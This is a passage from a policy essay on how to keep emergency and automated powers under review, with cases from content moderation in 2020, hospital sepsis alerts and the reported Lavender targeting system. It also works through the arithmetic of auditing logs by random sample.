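How well a time limit restrains an emergency power depends heavily on who must act to extend it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

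The yearly check on waivers in M-25-21 has the same weakness, because the official who granted the waiver also decides whether it is still needed.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed making emergency powers harder to keep than to obtain. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes letting a president act alone only until the legislature can meet and vote. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, and later extensions need 60%.

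Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. Those members would need good records, since they could hardly judge whether to extend a power without knowing how often officials had used it.

The votes on Section 702 give a rough idea of how strict this would be. The table shows support among members who voted.

| Vote | House | Senate | Ackerman's threshold |
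|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, original law | 69% | 71% | Simple majority |
| 2012, first extension | 72% | 76% | 60% |
| 2018, second extension | 61% | 66% | 70% |
| 2024, third extension | 65% | 64% | 80% |

Under Ackerman's thresholds, the programme would have ended in 2018. But Ackerman designed them for extensions of two months, not several years, and members might have voted differently if they had known a simple majority was not enough. The programme's supporters might also have offered stronger safeguards to win the extra votes.

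Once renewal requires an 80% vote, just over a fifth of the legislature can end a power that everyone else thinks necessary, and some threats last for years. A majority could also avoid the thresholds by making the power permanent in an ordinary law, as Britain did in 2000. Ackerman's approach would suit a broad AI power, such as permission to scan crowds for the length of an emergency, but it would do little about the first weeks of a surge, when a simple majority is enough and most of the records go missing.

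### When a limit blocks a justified use

Suppose someone kidnaps a child on an evening when the police have already reached their cap on searches. A detective has a clear image of the kidnapper, but the software blocks the search. A defender of executive discretion would say that no legislature can foresee every such case, and that a child's life should not depend on a fixed number.

Even when the cap blocks the shortcut, the detective can still ask a duty judge, who might answer within the hour if the court has planned for such calls. But an hour may be too long in a kidnapping.

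The rule could also let a more senior officer exceed the cap when there is a threat to life. That officer would sign for each extra search, and the system would notify an outside inspector immediately. The override could become routine, as it did in the Norwegian hospitals, so the inspector should publish a separate count of overrides. A force that used them every week would have to show why its cap was too low or its trigger too loose.

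Without such an override, the chief could break the rule openly and ask the public to accept it, as Oren Gross proposed. Few people would object to one unauthorised search that saved a child. The minimum record would help the chief justify the search by showing what the police knew at the time.

The cap also prevents harm. If 1% of the 3,850 unread searches in the example led officers to the wrong person, 38 people might face a mistaken visit or arrest that nobody had checked. The 1% is hypothetical, and nobody has good figures for the opposite risk either, even for the FBI's searches under Section 702.

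Caps on unreviewed use are a bad idea for some weapons. A missile defence crew cannot stop after 50 interceptions to wait for a reviewer. An automatic log and a fixed date for review would suit that crew better.

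## Who reads the records when volume rises?

Review of a missile defence crew's log can wait until a fixed date, but somebody still has to read it. Computers can store thousands of entries a second, while a careful reviewer may need 20 minutes for one. An organisation whose reviewers can't keep up may let the tool act without them, as YouTube and Facebook did in 2020, or switch the tool off, as a Michigan hospital did that spring. It may also check each case faster, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza.

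### YouTube and Facebook in the spring of 2020

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and human reviewers then decide whether to remove them. In March 2020 the company sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube says it chose to let its software remove videos by itself and accept more mistakes, rather than remove only as many as the remaining reviewers could check and leave more harmful ones online.

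Facebook also sent reviewers home and relied more on software. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020), the company's vice president for integrity, admitted that it couldn't always offer appeals. Users could still say they disagreed, and staff looked at many of these complaints. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that appeals fell to almost nothing in every category.

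The table compares January to March 2020 with April to June. The YouTube appeal figures come from MyJoyOnline and the reinstatement figures from The Verge Today. Most of the Facebook and Instagram figures come from an analysis by the digital-rights group EFF.

| Platform and rule | Removed | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all rules | About 6 million, then 11.4 million | 165,941, then 325,439 | About 41,000, then 160,000 |
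| Facebook, terrorism | 6.3 million, then 8.7 million | 180,100, then apparently none | 199,200, then 533,000 |
| Instagram, terrorism | 440,000, then 380,000 | 8,100, then none | 690, then 70 |

YouTube removed about twice as much content after it shifted away from human moderators. The earlier total is approximate because TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals and Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million. YouTube reversed 25% of appealed removals in the first quarter and 50% in the second, so its moderation software was probably making more mistakes.

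Nobody can work out the overall error rate from the appeals, because people appealed only about 3% of removals. If they appealed every mistake, YouTube wrongly removed about 160,000 videos in the second quarter. If mistakes were as common among the removals nobody appealed as among those people did, the figure was about 5.7 million. The real number is probably in between, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but many of them still don't. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen removals would have narrowed that range considerably.

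YouTube had prepared for the extra mistakes. It moved more staff to appeals and mostly stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against an account, for videos that no person had reviewed. In effect, it shifted some human review from before removal to after. This is reasonable for videos because YouTube can restore them.

Judging by the Instagram figures, many wrongly removed posts stayed down once users could no longer appeal. EFF contrasts these figures with Facebook's 533,000 restorations and attributes the difference to Facebook users' access to appeals. But Gizmodo found no sign that Facebook had processed any terrorism appeals that quarter either, so something else must explain the restorations. Facebook didn't explain them, but staff may have found a batch of mistakes and reversed them together.

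Losing reviewers also meant that Facebook missed harmful posts. The number of posts about suicide and self-injury that it acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, because its software relied heavily on human reviewers in that category. Facebook also stopped estimating how often users saw nudity or graphic violence. Rosen wrote that the company had "prioritized removing harmful content over measuring certain efforts". This choice is an example of the fourth view, and it left outsiders without the figures they needed to judge the result.

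By August, Facebook had many reviewers working from home. It expected to publish the missing estimates the following quarter and promised an outside audit of its figures from 2021. In September, YouTube began bringing back more human reviewers.

Six years later, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is replacing reviewers by choice. Language models have taken over half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta wants them to handle 90% of requests for some types of content by the end of this year. In its own tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations, so the mistakes of 2020 are a poor guide to today's tools. Some employees complain that Meta has too few measures of the models' performance, which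 Meta disputes.

Companies' counts of their own corrections can be wrong too. In May 2024 YouTube lowered its count of videos reinstated between July and September 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483 because of bugs in its reporting system.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Many American hospitals use software to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses read these alerts to treat patients rather than to check on colleagues, so the alerts are not oversight records. But like oversight records, they need someone to read them, and in 2020 the number of alerts rose much faster than hospitals could hire nurses.

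*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by the medical-records company Epic. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. A manager who based staffing on the number of patients would have assigned fewer people to read alerts as the number of alerts rose.

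The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. This stopped the interruptions along with any correct warnings. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study can't show whether the pause helped or harmed patients.

Epic has since replaced the model, and 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits. It performed better than the old one at all four health systems, but staff would still have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

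Most hospitals with predictive AI now report monitoring at least some of their models after launch. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 79%, with 58% monitoring all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same survey but puts the share monitoring all or most at 53%. Only about half of hospitals replied to the survey, and the answers don't show whether their monitoring would catch a jump like the one in 2020.

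Three quarters of the hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluating their models. Shared accountability could make the checks more thorough, or it could lead each group to assume that another is doing them, as some FBI staff did with the exigent letters.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain that doctors who act on an alert may prevent the illness it predicted. The alert then looks like a false alarm, so even under careful monitoring, a model that helps patients can seem to be getting worse. To correct for this, reviewers need to know what staff did after each alert.

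### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published Yuval Abraham's account of Lavender, a system that reportedly marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to The Washington Times (2024), Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had been involved in using AI to select people for assassination.

An extract published by Longreads (2024) reports that Lavender marked tens of thousands of people, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without checking why the system had chosen someone. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake,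 but not a man with no connection to a militant group.

The Israeli military denies most of this. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF wrote that it uses no AI system to identify militants and that the system in question is "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. It added that the database is not a list of people approved for attack, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that each strike needs its own assessment of the likely harm to civilians.

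The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but they may both be right about the checks, since busy officers may not carry out the full examination that a rule requires. Outsiders can't settle the matter. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That would make careful checks more important, but it doesn't show how long the checks took.

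Too many targets may be part of the explanation. An Israeli intelligence source said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to an earlier report cited by The Conversation. But the officer who described the 20-second checks reported doing dozens a day, according to Common Dreams, and sixty such checks take 20 minutes. Unless other work filled the rest of the shift, the officer had time for longer checks, and the lack of any requirement to do them probably mattered more than the number of targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, suggests that analysts trusted the machine too much, felt pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and were tired.

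An automatic log could show who is right if it recorded when an analyst opened each file, which documents they looked at and when they approved the target, but no such log is public. If most approvals came after 20 seconds with no document opened, the review was a formality. The military's account would look much stronger if analysts typically spent half an hour reading the intelligence.

### How many records to read

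Reviewers who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the records show improper use, and an auditor reads *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that one record is proper is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are proper is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one improper record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of the records are improper and the auditor reads 150, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%.

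The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 150 works almost equally well for a log of any size. The formula slightly understates the chance for small logs, because the sample covers a larger share of them. The exact chance is 96% for a log of 1,000 records and 95% for a log of a million. The police force in the earlier example ran 600 emergency searches a day, and its reviewers could read 50 a day. They would need 84 days to read a week's searches, but three days to read a sample of 150.

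| Share of records that are improper | Chance that a sample of 150 contains at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 29,956 |

Finding a violation is easier than measuring how common violations are. An auditor who finds three violations in 150 records would estimate a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. An auditor who finds none in 150 can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2%, but not that it is zero.

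The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, a 2% violation rate looks like 1%, and the chance of finding at least one drops from 95% to 78%. A reviewer who skims may miss nearly all the invented reasons, because they look fine until the reviewer opens the case file. Reviewing 150 records at 20 minutes each takes 50 hours, a little more than one person's working week, which most agencies could spare even in a crisis.

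The agency shouldn't choose which records are sampled, or learn which were chosen while it can still change them. An outside inspector could draw the sample at random after the agency has sent a digital fingerprint of the day's records to someone outside it.

### What a sample misses

Auditors can't sample records that don't exist. Suppose a force ran 1,000 searches in a month, recorded 600, and made 20 improper searches, all among the 400 it didn't record. An auditor could read all 600 records and find nothing wrong. If the auditor instead drew 150 searches from the supplier's bill and asked for the record of each, about 60 would have no record. Auditors should therefore sample from a list that the force doesn't write, when one exists.

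A sample of the whole log can also miss a bad unit. If one unit makes 5% of the searches and a tenth of them are improper, those improper searches are only 0.5% of the total, and a sample of 150 records has about a 53% chance of including one. A sample of 30 records from that unit alone has a 96% chance. An inspector who has doubts about a unit should sample it separately.

Random samples are least useful for rare and grave errors. US forces reportedly struck 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war with Iran, and a random sample of 150 would have had about a 1% chance of including the school at Minab. Such cases need targeted review, in which someone always reads the full record after certain events. For military AI, those events might be any credible report of civilian deaths, any strike on or near a school or hospital, and any warning that a user dismissed. For police face searches,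 they might be any arrest that followed a match and any search whose case number didn't exist at the time.

Targeted review has its own weaknesses. Somebody must notice the event, which is harder once the staff who collect reports of civilian harm have gone. The workload also grows with the surge, unlike that of a random sample. And the results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because reviewers only look at cases that already seemed suspicious. YouTube reversed half of the removals that people appealed, but that doesn't mean half of all its removals were mistakes. An agency needs both kinds of review and should publish the results separately.

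### Reserve reviewers and later review

Targeted reviews multiply in a surge, so an agency needs extra people who can do them. It should train these reserve reviewers in advance and give them accounts and any security clearance they need, because none of this can be arranged quickly in an emergency. YouTube planned for this by adding staff to handle appeals when it expected more mistakes. Chicago's police instead took reviewers away in 2020, sending the officers who review uses of force to help police the protests.

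The reserve should come from outside the agency, for example from an audit office or a group of retired judges, rather than from a neighbouring police force, which could easily be dealing with the same riot. The reviewers should also practise in the place where they would have to work during a crisis. Gizmodo reported that in 2020 many of Facebook's moderators could not do their job well, or at all, from home.

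Some review will still have to wait, so the law should set its date before the emergency begins. It should also bar the agency from deleting the records until the review is over. The reviewers should sample each week of the surge separately, because quieter weeks may otherwise obscure the worst one. Missing the date should carry a penalty, such as the loss of the emergency exception. Otherwise the review may be delayed like the Minab inquiry, whose findings were still unpublished almost nine months after the strike.

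How long a review can wait depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A video removed by mistake can be restored two months later, though it will have lost some viewers. Nobody can reverse an air strike, and reviewing it can only prevent the next mistake, so the review should start while the campaign is still going on. An inspector could read 150 of the first day's 1,000 targets within a week and warn commanders if the intelligence behind many of them was years old.

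### Asking for one full record

An agency can find out before a crisis whether its records would be any use to a reviewer. The proof drill that Kostakis Bouzoukas describes in The Regulatory Review asks a team to rebuild one real case against the clock. The finished file needs four parts:

- what went into the system, what came out, what people did next and when;
- the version of the system in use and its settings;
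- the main information behind the result, and where it came from;
- who was responsible for checking the case, what checks they made, and what changed afterwards.

For a target Lavender had marked, the third part would show the intelligence behind the suspicion, and the fourth would show whether anyone had examined it.

Each drill checks one case, so the same formula applies. If 40% of an agency's records are missing and an outsider picks the cases from an independent list, one drill has a 40% chance of exposing the problem and five drills have a 92% chance. But if the records exist and 2% of them show improper use, five drills have only about a 10% chance of including one of those records. Drills are therefore much better at finding a broken record system than at finding occasional misuse.

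Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of weak controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. Somebody must then fix the gap, and the team must repeat the drill. To prepare for a surge, the outsider should pick a case from the busiest hour of the previous surge, and the team should rebuild it with several usual members absent.
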